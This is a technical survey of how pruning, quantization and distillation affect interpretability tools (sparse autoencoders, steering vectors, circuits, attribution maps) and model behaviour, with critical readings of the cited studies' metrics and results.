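Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, tested whether an original model's SAEs remain usable after pruning, and proposed a theory of why some pruning methods damage them more. Take one layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. Pruning changes the weights by $\Delta W$ and therefore changes the layer's output by $\Delta W x$. The perturbation energy is the average squared size of that change:

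$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta W x \rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big(\Delta W\, \Sigma\, \Delta W^\top\big), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top].$$

The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the mean square of each input, and the other entries record how the inputs vary together.

Suppose a layer has two unrelated inputs with mean squares of 100 and 1, and one output that gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.5. Deleting the 0.2 removes 0.04 × 100 = 4 units of energy from the output, while deleting the 0.5 removes 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. Magnitude pruning deletes the 0.2 because it is the smaller weight, which removes 16 times as much energy as deleting the 0.5 would. In effect, it treats every input direction as equally strong. Wanda uses the diagonal of $\Sigma$ to account for the difference in input strength, so it deletes the 0.5 instead.

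SparseGPT, a third pruning method, approximately minimises the full expression, which matters when inputs are correlated. If two inputs are always equal, with a mean square of 1, and their weights are 0.3 and −0.3, their contributions cancel, so deleting both weights changes nothing. Wanda's scores, however, add up to an estimated error of 0.18. In theory, magnitude pruning should therefore do the most damage and SparseGPT the least.

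The link to SAEs is a bound on reconstruction error. Writing $f$ for the SAE, $x$ for a hidden state and $x'$ for its pruned version, their theorem amounts to

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert x' - f(x') \rVert^2} \;\leq\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - f(x) \rVert^2} + (1+L)\,\varepsilon.$$

$L$ is the largest factor by which the SAE can magnify a small change in its input. The new error is at most the old error plus the size of the shift in the hidden state and the size of the resulting change in the SAE's output.

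An upper limit on reconstruction error can't establish Gupte and colleagues' claim that perturbation energy "governs" the damage, and the limit doesn't cover ablations. The theorem also assumes that $L$ is finite, which isn't true of the SAEs in their main experiment. With the activation thresholds in Gemma's published SAEs, an arbitrarily small change in the hidden state can cause a large jump in the reconstruction.

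### Two intervention scores

The study used two scores designed to compare SAEs, from *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024). Both measure how the accuracy of linear probes trained on hidden states changes when a few SAE features are removed.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe. One version uses short biographies of professors and nurses. The tester trains the probe only on male professors and female nurses, so it learns to rely partly on gender. The tester then finds the features most responsible for detecting gender, sets them to zero, and tests the biased probe on a balanced set that includes female professors and male nurses. The score is

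$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{biased}}},$$

where $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. If the biased probe scores 65%, the clean one 95%, and the biased one 74% after the ablation, SCR is 9/30, or 0.30. A score of 1 would mean that the ablation had recovered all the accuracy lost to the bias.

To choose the features, the tester ranks them by

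$$(d_a \cdot P)\,(\bar{a}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{a}_{\text{neg}}),$$

where $d_a$ is the feature's direction, $P$ is the probe's weight vector, and the two averages are the feature's mean activation on texts with and without the concept. A feature ranks highly if it pushes the probe's score strongly and fires much more on one kind of text than on the other.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures how selective an ablation is. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) defines the score as the average accuracy lost by the targeted probes minus the average lost by the others. In an example from Gupte and colleagues, removing the features for book reviews lowers accuracy by 30 points for the book probe, 5 for an electronics probe and 1 for a home-supplies probe. The other two probes lose 3 points on average, so TPP is 30 − 3 = 27 points, or 0.27.

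Neither score tests the model's own output. Karvonen and colleagues apply the probes directly to the SAE's output, so the model's later layers don't affect either score. In the "rejette" example, where pruning damaged only the later weights, both scores would stay the same. Gupte and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that SCR would detect a feature that fires correctly but no longer influences the model. A lower score means that removing a few entries of the original dictionary no longer separates the concepts as cleanly.

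### Half-pruned Gemma

In the main experiment, the researchers deleted 50% of the weights of Gemma-2-2B, which has a published SAE for each of its 26 layers. They removed ten features at a time. These are the averages for the nine middle layers.

| Measure | Original | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation energy | – | 47.1 | 21.2 | 20.7 |
| KL score | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.987 |
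| Variance explained | 0.876 | 0.778 | 0.851 | 0.828 |
| SCR | 0.305 | 0.130 | 0.240 | 0.210 |
| TPP | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.030 | 0.026 |

The KL score measures how little the model's predictions change when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the hidden state. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and replacing the hidden state with zeros scores 0. Under magnitude pruning, the KL score fell by only 0.025, while SCR fell by more than half and TPP by almost four fifths. Gupte and colleagues conclude that good average reconstruction isn't enough to certify an SAE.

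That conclusion is right, but the contrast depends partly on how the scores are scaled. The KL score's distance from a perfect score more than tripled, from 0.011 to 0.036. The KL score also probably compares the pruned model with itself, with and without the SAE. Otherwise, it would be hard to explain why Wanda's score matches the original's.

Both intervention scores are noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran them repeatedly on the same SAE with different random seeds. For SCR with ten features, the scores from two single runs had to differ by at least 0.031 to be distinguishable. When few features were removed, TPP's standard deviation was 16% to 39% of its average, because the score was close to zero. Chanin also found that SCR with ten features fell during training for two of four SAEs, and recommends against using either score to evaluate SAEs.

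The damage from magnitude pruning is still too large and consistent to be noise. SCR fell by 0.175 on average, and TPP fell in all nine middle layers. But TPP had little room to fall, because even in the original model, removing ten features lowered the targeted probe's accuracy by only about four points more than the other probes' accuracy.

The predicted order of the two better methods was wrong. SparseGPT had the lowest perturbation energy, but Wanda scored better on eight of the nine measures in the middle layers, and its SCR was higher in 24 of the 26 layers. The tables therefore contradict the text's claim that results follow the theory "without exception". Perturbation energy helps explain why magnitude pruning is so much worse, but it doesn't explain the smaller difference between Wanda and SparseGPT.

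The study also reports that middle layers are the most vulnerable. This is clearest for SCR, which magnitude pruning reduced by 57% in the middle layers and 18% in the late ones. But TPP and variance explained both fell slightly more in the late layers than in the middle ones (83% against 79% for TPP, and 13% against 11% for variance explained). Gupte and colleagues found that perturbation energy was lowest in the middle layers themselves, so they attribute the vulnerability to damage accumulating from earlier layers, although accumulation alone would make the late layers even more vulnerable.

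They used this finding to prune early layers less and later ones more. At the same average sparsity, perplexity fell from 212 to 148 with Wanda and from 141 to 98 with SparseGPT. They didn't measure SCR or TPP on these models, so the result doesn't show that the features survived better. All four perplexities are far above the 13.44 that Randrianantenaina and colleagues reported for a half-pruned Gemma-2-2B, so this may be another study in which Gemma 2 wasn't running properly.

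Results for the other models are less regular. Gemma-2-9B followed the same pattern as the smaller Gemma. On Mistral-7B, magnitude pruning left SCR unchanged at 0.363 but cut TPP from 0.050 to 0.021. On Pythia-70M, magnitude pruning lowered the KL score from 0.926 to 0.642, yet TPP dropped only from 0.051 to 0.042. That was still slightly higher than with the other two methods, so ranking the pruned Pythia models by TPP would put the most damaged one first.

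### An ablation test dominated by reconstruction error

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* tested whether features that survive pruning affect the model's output more than those that don't. For each pair of original and pruned models, the researchers took the 100 features with the closest matches in the other model's dictionary and the 100 with the most distant matches. They removed one feature at a time and measured the resulting KL divergence in the model's output at the last token of 64 prompts.

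| Model | Closest matches (nats) | Most distant matches (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, original | 0.695 | 0.696 |
| Gemma 3 1B, 30% pruned with Wanda | 0.268 | 0.266 |
| Gemma 2 2B, original | 0.907 | 0.896 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 30% pruned with Wanda | 0.684 | 0.686 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, original | 0.497 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 30% pruned with Wanda | 0.565 | 0.566 |

The researchers conclude that a feature's survival doesn't predict its importance. But the effects of removing features are suspiciously large and uniform. About 64 features are active on each token, so removing one should rarely change the output by 0.7 nats. The average feature in Gemma 3's dictionary fires on fewer than two tokens of a 256-token prompt, so in many prompts there would have been almost nothing to remove.

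The likely cause is that the researchers compared the edited model's output with that of the *untouched* model. To make the edit, they encoded the hidden state with the SAE, set one feature to zero, decoded the result, and put it into the model. The difference in output therefore includes the effect of everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, and their SAE for the original Gemma 3 left 37% of the variance unexplained. Suppose this error alone produces a KL divergence of 0.690 nats, an important feature adds 0.005, and a trivial one adds 0.001. (KL divergences don't add up exactly, but the example shows the scale of the problem.) The totals would be 0.695 and 0.691, which differ by less than 1% even though one feature has five times the effect of the other.

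The null result is therefore uninformative. The researchers could fix the test by comparing the output after a full reconstruction with the output after the same reconstruction minus one feature. They could also subtract the feature from the real hidden state, as in the ablation formula above.

The same problem affects their second finding, that ablations had much less effect on the pruned Gemma 3 than on the original (0.268 nats against 0.695). They suggest that pruning made the model spread information over more features. But the pruned model had a perplexity of 822, compared with 64 for the original, so it may have responded less to any change in its hidden states.

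### Steering quantized models

Steering has produced better evidence because researchers measured the text the models wrote. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) used the bitsandbytes library to test four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters at 16, 8 and 4 bits. They made a steering vector for sentiment by subtracting the average hidden state for negative examples from the average for positive ones. They made a second vector from wordy and terse answers to control the length of a model's reasoning.

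The vectors hardly changed direction. The 8-bit vectors had cosine similarities of 0.989 to 0.998 with the same model's 16-bit vector, and the 4-bit vectors had similarities of 0.945 to 0.990. The lowest value, 0.945, corresponds to a rotation of 19 degrees. Tsatsos found larger rotations of 30 to 35 degrees after DeepSeek's retraining, and probes still worked almost as well as before.

Similar directions can have different effects, so the researchers also compared the text the models produced when steered. They found the strength needed to produce a given change in sentiment, then measured how much steering at that strength reduced performance on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The quantized models needed between 0.74 and 1.12 times the strength the original model needed, with no consistent trend.

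At 8 bits, steering reduced maths accuracy by one percentage point less than in the originals, with a 90% interval from 2.6 points less to 0.7 points more. At 4 bits, the estimate was 1.7 points less, but the interval ran from 6.7 points less to 3.3 points more, so a modest extra loss is still possible. These averages cover three models because the researchers didn't test Gemma on sentiment.

Quantization did more harm to the models' unsteered accuracy. Mistral's fell from 0.545 at 16 bits to 0.480 at 8 bits and 0.365 at 4 bits, while the other three models lost between 2 and 5 points at 4 bits. Mistral's loss also distorts the steering comparison. At 4 bits, steering appeared to lower its accuracy by 8 points less than in the original, but its accuracy had already fallen 18 points and had less room to drop. A tester should therefore report unsteered accuracy alongside the drop from steering.

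Steering for reasoning length failed in much the same ways, and at similar steering strengths, at every precision. Strengthening the vector in one direction gradually lengthened the reasoning until the models ran on without stopping. Strengthening it in the other direction shortened the reasoning by at most 12% to 30%, depending on the model, before the models suddenly produced nothing.

Bhandari and Wade computed a new vector from each quantized model, so they didn't test whether the original's vector still works. Makarov (2026) tested this in *One Vector or Many?* by trying to make text from Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B less toxic. Some of Makarov's methods add one vector to every hidden state. Others use a steering map, which has more parts for quantization to disturb. The map groups the hidden states for toxic text into clusters, gives each cluster its own displacement, and moves each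 new hidden state mainly according to the nearest clusters.

For the single vector and for most of the maps, transferring the original's version to the 4-bit model worked about as well as fitting a new one. None of the 24 comparisons showed a significant difference in toxicity that favoured refitting. By the 95% intervals, the extra toxicity left by a transferred version is at most 14% of what the single vector leaves. At the highest strength, that vector removed 76% to 85% of the toxicity, so the extra is at most 2% to 3% of the unsteered model's toxicity. For one type of map, a newly fitted version did worse than the transferred one, but that type also changed a lot when Makarov refitted it at full precision.

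As with Mistral, the unsteered models changed too. At 4 bits, toxicity rose by 12% on Granite and 8% on Gemma, although the rise on Gemma wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests.

These results are reassuring for operators who want to reuse a steering vector, but they cover only strong pushes along broad directions. Makarov's highest steering strength was three times the average difference between toxic and non-toxic hidden states. Later layers could respond to a push that large even if they no longer responded to the small natural activation of a narrow feature. Duan found that weak features suffer most from rounding, and nobody has tested whether the weak features that remain keep their effect on the output.

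### Attention heads in a teacher and its student

An SAE feature in a teacher may have no exact counterpart in a student, but both models have attention heads and MLPs that a tester can switch off. Haskins and Adams (2026), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared the 12-layer GPT-2 with its 6-layer student, DistilGPT2. They gave both models texts such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2", ending where the next number should appear. The teacher scored the correct number 6.12 higher than the last number in the text, and the student scored it 3.75 higher.

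They switched off an attention head by replacing its output with its average output on scrambled number sequences. They matched heads by what the heads attended to and found three pairs in which both heads did the same job. The table also gives their percentages as points of margin lost.

| Job of the head | Teacher's margin lost | In points | Student's margin lost | In points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
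| Detect the numbers | 33% | 2.0 | 88% | 3.3 |
| Copy number information to the last token | 42% | 2.5 | 73% | 2.7 |
| Find the next number | 35% | 2.1 | 78% | 2.9 |

Haskins and Adams conclude that the student relies more heavily on each head because it has fewer backups. But the difference is much smaller in points than in percentages, and it nearly disappears for the copying heads. The student's percentages are high partly because its margin was smaller to begin with.

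The student's MLPs had also changed. One resembled two neighbouring MLPs in the teacher, as if it combined their functions. Another teacher MLP, which pushed the output slightly towards repeating the last number, had no clear counterpart in the student. Losing it probably helped the student, so a missing component does not always make the compressed model worse.

Averaged over all heads and MLPs, switching off one component hurt the student four times as much as the teacher. The student has half as many components, so we would expect about twice the effect even if both models spread their computation across components in the same way. The rest may come from distillation or from having fewer layers. An ordinary 6-layer model trained without a teacher would help separate these two explanations, but the study didn't include one. It found the same tendency in two other pairs, BERT with DistilBERT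 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with a 4-billion-parameter student.

The researchers also propose an alignment score to replace this slow manual comparison. It matches each teacher component with the most similar one in the student and averages

$$S \cdot \big(1 - |I_T - I_S|\big),$$

where $S$ is the similarity of their activations and $I_T$ and $I_S$ are their effects when ablated, scaled so that the largest effect in each model is 1. GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 scored 0.945 on the number task, although their margins differed by 2.2 points. BERT and DistilBERT scored only 0.887, although their margins differed by just 0.9. Similar task performance can therefore accompany less similar internals.

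The alignment score is not very sensitive, because it gives every component equal weight and most components hardly matter. GPT-2 has 144 heads and 12 MLPs. If ten important components each differed in effect by 0.5 and everything else matched perfectly, the score would still be 0.97. Even GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which aren't teacher and student, scored 0.765. When the task used number words instead of digits, the gap between GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 grew to 5.5 points, but the score fell only from 0.945 to 0.940.

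### Attribution maps in image classifiers

An attribution map estimates which parts of an input drove a decision, without removing anything. Czufarow and Babin (2026), in *Transferring Visual Explanations*, used such maps to compare image classifiers before and after distillation. Grad-CAM produces a coarse map of the important regions, and Guided Grad-CAM adds detail at the level of pixels. The researchers measured the share of each map that fell on the object in the picture, as outlined by human annotators. This is part of their results:

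| Student | Teacher | Coarse map, before → after | Fine map, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | ResNet-152 | 0.063 → 0.083 | 0.228 → 0.185 |
| MobileNetV4-Small | ResNet-152 | 0.069 → 0.070 | 0.159 → 0.125 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ResNet-152 | 0.086 → 0.070 | 0.045 → 0.060 |
| ViT-S | ResNet-152 | 0.052 → 0.079 | 0.069 → 0.087 |
| ViT-S | ViT-L | 0.052 → 0.100 | 0.069 → 0.032 |

The first three students are convolutional networks and ViT-S is a vision transformer. Czufarow and Babin conclude that distillation preserves coarse maps but degrades fine ones in convolutional students, and improves both in the transformer. The first two students and the fourth row fit this account, but EfficientNet-B0's coarse map got worse and its fine map improved. ViT-S also lost half its fine score when it was distilled from another transformer.

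Scoring maps against object outlines doesn't show whether a student inherited its teacher's maps, since two networks could put equal shares of their maps on different parts of the same object. Teaching sometimes moved a student's scores away from its teacher's, as when ResNet-34's fine score fell from 0.228 to 0.185 under ResNet-152, which scored 0.339. The last row is the best sign of inheritance, because ViT-L and its student both scored 0.100 and 0.032. By the study's own standard, though, this is a failure, because the student copied a teacher with a poor fine map.

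The gains in coarse maps may not be real. In a second experiment, which varied the weight given to the teacher's outputs during training, the same ResNet-34 trained without a teacher had a coarse score of 0.092 instead of 0.063. A student trained with the middle setting scored 0.082, almost the same as in the table. That is a 30% gain over the first baseline but a 10% loss from the second. This student's decline in fine maps is more consistent, appearing against both baselines and at every setting. It ranged from 8% to 20%, and was largest when the teacher's outputs had the most weight.

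## Comparing behaviour directly, and whether internal tests predict it

A compressed model can keep its original's score and still answer many questions differently. In recent tests of common 4-bit formats, 2% to 6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, while accuracy moved by less than two percentage points. Heavier compression can remove specific abilities. At about 2.6 bits per weight, some very small models lost the ability to define up to two thirds of the rare words they had known. Nobody seems to have shown that an internal test can predict which answers or words a compressed model will lose.

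### From average scores to individual answers

Perplexity and benchmark accuracy are the coarsest behavioural measures, because they score each model separately against the right answer. KL divergence compares the two models directly, but testers usually report only its average. Comparing the models' answers one by one shows which questions the compressed model now handles differently. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) classify perplexity and accuracy as capability metrics, and KL divergence and changed answers as distance metrics. They argue that compression calls for distance metrics because the compressed model is meant to imitate the original.

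Here is a made-up case in which both models answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly:

| | Compressed right | Compressed wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Original wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The accuracy is identical, but the models differ on 20 questions. Someone who relied on the original's 80 right answers would lose one in eight of them. Even two unrelated models with 80% accuracy would both be right on 64 questions and both wrong on 4, on average, so they would agree on 68. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds that level, as a share of the most it could:

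$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375.$$

The table also understates the difference, since two models can give different wrong answers to the same question.

Researchers noticed this problem in image classifiers before they studied it in language models. Hooker and colleagues found in 2019 that compressed classifiers kept their overall accuracy but diverged considerably from the originals on a narrow, underrepresented subset of examples, as *Saying, Not Knowing* recounts. In 2021, Stanton and colleagues showed that distilled students often fail to match their teachers' predictions even when they have the capacity to, mainly because the optimisation is difficult. They also found that matching the teacher more closely doesn't always make a student more accurate.

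Dutta and colleagues compared large language models with their quantized versions, testing six quantization schemes on Llama 2 and Yi chat models with seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the original's, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or wrong to right. Only GPTQ at 8 bits caused few flips.

The gains nearly match the losses, even though a changed answer has more ways to be wrong than right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, the gap in probability between a model's two most probable options. On the MMLU exam, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change. One 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. Suppose the original gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. The 4-bit version then loses 30 right answers and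 changes 53 wrong ones, about 18 of which become right if it picks among the other three options at random. Accuracy falls by only about 1.2 points, although about 48 answers have switched between right and wrong.

### Current models and quantizers

Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, tested five models at six precision levels in llama.cpp. They compared an older 4-bit format, Q4_0, with a newer one, Q4_K, which keeps sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. These are the results on PIQA, a set of 1,838 questions about everyday physical situations:

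| Model | Format | Accuracy, original → 4-bit | Answers flipped | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Q4_K | 77.3% → 77.1% | 2.7% | 0.052 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Q4_0 | 77.3% → 77.2% | 4.1% | 0.215 |
| Mistral 7B | Q4_K | 78.8% → 77.6% | 3.3% | 0.009 |
| Mistral 7B | Q4_0 | 78.8% → 76.9% | 4.1% | 0.030 |
| Teuken 7B | Q4_K | 68.9% → 69.2% | 3.4% | 0.136 |
| Teuken 7B | Q4_0 | 68.9% → 68.7% | 4.8% | 0.560 |

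Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two models' probabilities. If "oui" falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and "non" rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the total variation is 0.4.

In the second row, about 75 answers flipped but the score changed by only about two questions. The newer format caused fewer flips for every model, which accuracy alone would not have shown for Llama. Total variation predicted flips poorly in this table. Llama and Mistral had the same flip rate in the older format, but their total variation differed sevenfold. This is probably because Qamar and colleagues measured total variation only for the next token after the prompt, but chose each answer by the probability of its full text.

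Perfect agreement can also be misleading if a model gives the same answer to every question. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the two smallest models always answered "True", so they scored 62.2% with no flips at any precision down to 2 bits.

When small models do give varied answers, compression can change many of those answers before accuracy falls. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compared lower-precision copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter model with its 8-bit copy on four-choice questions. Accuracy was 49.8% at 6.25 bits per weight and 49.5% at 8 bits, but 15.8% of the answers differed. At 4 bits, accuracy was 36.8% and half the answers had changed. The changed answers include those that went from one wrong choice to another. The 8-bit copy differed from the 16-bit original on 5.0% of questions.

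Reports of much larger disagreement need checking. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) counts the questions that the original and compressed models both answer correctly. Its best result was for a 6-bit Mistral 7B on science questions, where both models were right 68.2% of the time. The paper calls the remaining 31.8% the flip rate, but this wrongly includes questions that both models got wrong. The original scored 80.8% and the 6-bit version 71.0%, so 12.6% of answers went from right to wrong and 2.8% from wrong to right, a flip rate of 15.4%.

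Even 15.4% is probably too high. Mistral's accuracy had already fallen to 71.0% at 8 bits and was 71.2% in the Q4_K format. Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity similarly rose from 6.45 to 8.12 at 8 bits and only slightly further, to 8.35, in Q4_K. Rounding to 8 bits shouldn't do far more damage than going from 8 bits to 4, so Rababah and colleagues may have scored the originals and the quantized models differently.

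### What a KL divergence means in changed tokens

Reports often give only an average KL divergence, and its size is hard to interpret. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested 802 compressed or deliberately perturbed copies of 19 models. Each copy read the same text as its original, and Felicio counted how often its most likely next token was different. This share was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. For KL divergence, the relationship was approximately

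$$\text{share of tokens changed} \approx c\,\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

The number of changed tokens grows with the square root of KL divergence. This is because a small change in a model's scores shifts the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to the size of the change, while KL divergence grows with the square of that size. Cutting KL divergence to a quarter therefore only halves the number of changed tokens.

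The constant $c$ ranged from 0.13 to 0.57, depending on the model and the text, so a divergence of 0.01 nats could mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of tokens changed. Most of this variation comes from how evenly the divergence is spread across tokens. If every token has a divergence of 0.01 nats, the average square root is 0.1. If one token in 100 has a divergence of 1 nat and the rest have none, the average divergence is the same, but the average square root is only 0.01, so the formula would predict about a tenth as many changed tokens. The divergence is concentrated in this way on maths problems, where models are nearly certain of most tokens.

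KL divergence reliably ranks compressed models that share an original and are tested on the same text, but comparing KL figures from different reports is risky. Felicio compared pairs of copies across models and texts, including only pairs whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. KL divergence was lower for the copy with *more* changed tokens in 11% of cases, compared with 1% for total variation.

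Computing KL divergence at low precision can also give very inaccurate results. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) found that one common 16-bit calculation gave between 0% and 58% of the true value for an 8-bit model, depending on how many rows of data it handled at once. The errors are worst for the compressed models closest to their originals.

None of these measures shows how much a changed token matters. Felicio compared two pruned versions of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 that had the same KL divergence on maths problems (0.10 nats) and nearly the same share of changed tokens. Magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda pruning raised it by 4.8.

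The effect of compression may depend on which tokens it changes. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compared reasoning models with their 3-bit versions and found that they diverged most at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which often open a new line of reasoning. They barely diverged at the tokens that carry out a calculation. Changing a few of the words that open a new line of reasoning can change the direction of the whole answer.

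### Rare words in small quantized models

*Saying, Not Knowing* shows how an average can hide the loss of a specific ability. The researchers tested 27 quantized models with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters, in the versions people download, on 429 rare English words such as "dirge" and "recondite". One task was to write three sentences containing a given word, and the other was to define the word in one sentence.

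A program scored the definitions against a list of accepted synonyms. The researchers then had two language models judge all 98,409 definitions in the study without seeing which model had written them. For the small models in the main finding, using the principal judge's verdicts instead of the program's scores changed the measured losses by at most 8 percentage points.

The table shows some results for Q2_K, a format that uses about 2.6 bits per weight. The last two columns give the relative change in correct definitions for the rare words and for 100 common words.

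| Model | Sentences with the word | Correct definitions | Change, rare words | Change, common words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 H 1B | 91% → 89% | 84% → 48% | −44% | −12% |
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 97% → 93% | 72% → 37% | −49% | −8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78% → 53% | 87% → 29% | −67% | −37% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96% → 92% | 89% → 77% | −14% | +4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95% → 91% | 90% → 87% | −4% | not tested |

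Granite lost the definitions of 179 words and gained 21. Every model under 2 billion parameters with a Q2_K version lost at least 20% of its definitions. Most models above 3 billion did much better, but three became unusable and a fourth, Phi-4-mini, lost 43% of its definitions. These losses came from unusually heavy compression. At 4 bits, the standard format caused no significant loss in any of the main models with at least a billion parameters.

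The common words show that definitions aren't simply a harder task that any damage would affect. Among the rare words Granite could originally define, it also lost the definitions of 57% of the rarest third and 37% of the least rare third. The "saying" half of the result is weaker, because the prompt supplies the word, so a model can succeed by copying it, and the scoring ignores whether the sentence makes sense. For example, Granite's 2-bit version got credit for "We decided to take a dirge through Europe".

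Perplexity was a useful warning sign, but it couldn't show what a model had lost. Across nine sets of quantized models, larger increases in perplexity went with larger losses of definitions, with a rank correlation of 0.96. But perplexity rose by similar amounts for Qwen2.5 7B (45%) and Granite (48%), while Qwen lost 4% of its definitions and Granite lost 44%. Results also differed between publishers of the same model, with one 2-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B losing 61% of its definitions and another losing 44%.

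### Losses of factual knowledge

Factual recall usually suffers much less at 4 and 8 bits. In *Through a Compressed Lens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked three models to complete 9,696 factual statements about subjects such as company headquarters and people's parents. The figures are the percentages of statements completed correctly.

| Model | Original | bitsandbytes, 8-bit | bitsandbytes, 4-bit | AWQ | GPTQ |
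|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.3 | 63.0 | 60.7 | 60.6 | 60.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.1 | 73.1 | 70.3 | 70.6 | 25.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.6 | 77.0 | 72.2 | 71.8 | 71.4 |

The GPTQ column is for 4-bit versions. The study labels Llama's as 8-bit, but its list of models contains only a 4-bit one. The models lost less than a point at 8 bits, while most lost 2 to 6 points at 4 bits.

The GPTQ version of Qwen2.5 14B scored 1% at naming people's mothers, down from 59% for the original, which Wang and colleagues ignore when they call the losses modest. It may not have forgotten these facts, because it nearly matched the original (23.3% against 24.7%) on a second dataset, which asks questions such as who the mother of the singer of "Superstition" is. A fault in how this version handled the first set of prompts would explain both results. On the second dataset, the GPTQ version of Llama 3 scored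 20.9% and the original only 4.5%, but a difference in setup is a more likely explanation than a fivefold gain from compression.

*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) examined which facts four models lost when the numbers passing through them were quantized to 4 bits. Each model lost 139 to 164 right answers and gained only 44 to 58, whereas losses and gains nearly cancelled in the multiple-choice tests. The models lost 43% to 51% of the right answers that no other model in the study gave, but only 6% to 9% of those that all the others gave. The gap remained among questions that the original model had answered with similar confidence.

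*Saying, Not Knowing* cites evidence from Wu and colleagues (2026) against the suggestion that compressed models lose obscure facts first. They tested three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters under eleven compression methods, and the models lost a larger share of their original accuracy on questions about popular subjects than on questions about obscure ones. They measured popularity by Wikipedia page views, which may not match how well a model has learned a fact.

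A compressed model may still retain a fact that it gets wrong. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that pruned models could often pick the right answer from a list when they no longer produced it themselves. When asked when the Azores were discovered, one original model answered "Around 1427" and its pruned version answered "the 15th century". The pruned model still chose the right date from a list, and it ranked the date's first token third most likely. Its own answer was vaguer but not false, so exact scoring can exaggerate the loss. Multiple choice can hide a loss, because recognising an answer is easier than producing it.

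### Whether internal tests predict the losses

A good internal test would show which abilities a compressed model had lost without having to test each one. Two studies examined the internals of quantized models and also tested their factual recall.

Wang and colleagues scored each neuron by how much it raised the log probability of the right answer, and set a threshold that 300 MLP neurons in the original model reached. Fewer neurons reached it after quantization, with the largest drops in the last layers. The scores help locate the damage but don't predict it. They are based on the probability of the right answer, so they should fall when the model gets worse at giving that answer. The researchers also examined only four types of fact, chosen because accuracy on them had dropped. They would need to include facts on which accuracy had not dropped to find out whether the scores differ between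 the two groups.

*From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers to see which token each layer would predict. In a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B, the right answer still emerged in the middle to late layers, but more weakly than in the original. At 2 bits, its probability stayed near zero in every layer. The test distinguishes weakened recall from complete failure, but the final layer's reading is the model's output, so the last few layers can't provide an independent prediction of it.

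Hidden states can also stay the same while behaviour changes. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) studied models that had acquired a preference for pandas during fine-tuning. The direction associated with this preference stayed largely intact under both 4-bit quantization with HQQ and random noise. But HQQ raised the probability of answering "panda" by up to 16 percentage points, while the noise lowered it by 1 to 22 points. Measuring how well the direction survived would not have predicted whether the preference grew or shrank.

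In another test, the researchers quantized only the output layer, to 3 bits, and the preference fell from 53–56% to 41–42%. The output layer acts after the last hidden state, so unless a model also uses those weights to embed its input, quantizing them leaves every hidden state for a given text unchanged. Linear probes and SAEs would then give perfect scores even if the model's answers changed.

Internal tests can also fail in the opposite way, by detecting clear changes that have little visible effect. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) trained a classifier to tell from hidden states whether a model was running at 16, 8 or 4 bits. The classifier was almost always right in the early and middle layers, but the generated text identified the precision no better than chance. An alarm that reacted to any internal change would therefore go off constantly.

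The hypothesis that rare-word definitions fail because they combine many blurred features remains untested. *Saying, Not Knowing* also offers a simpler explanation, that the original model may have preferred the right words by only a small margin. It cites Hua and colleagues (2026), who found that the answers an original model was least confident about were three to eleven times as likely to flip after quantization. Both explanations could be true, since blurred features might make the margins small.

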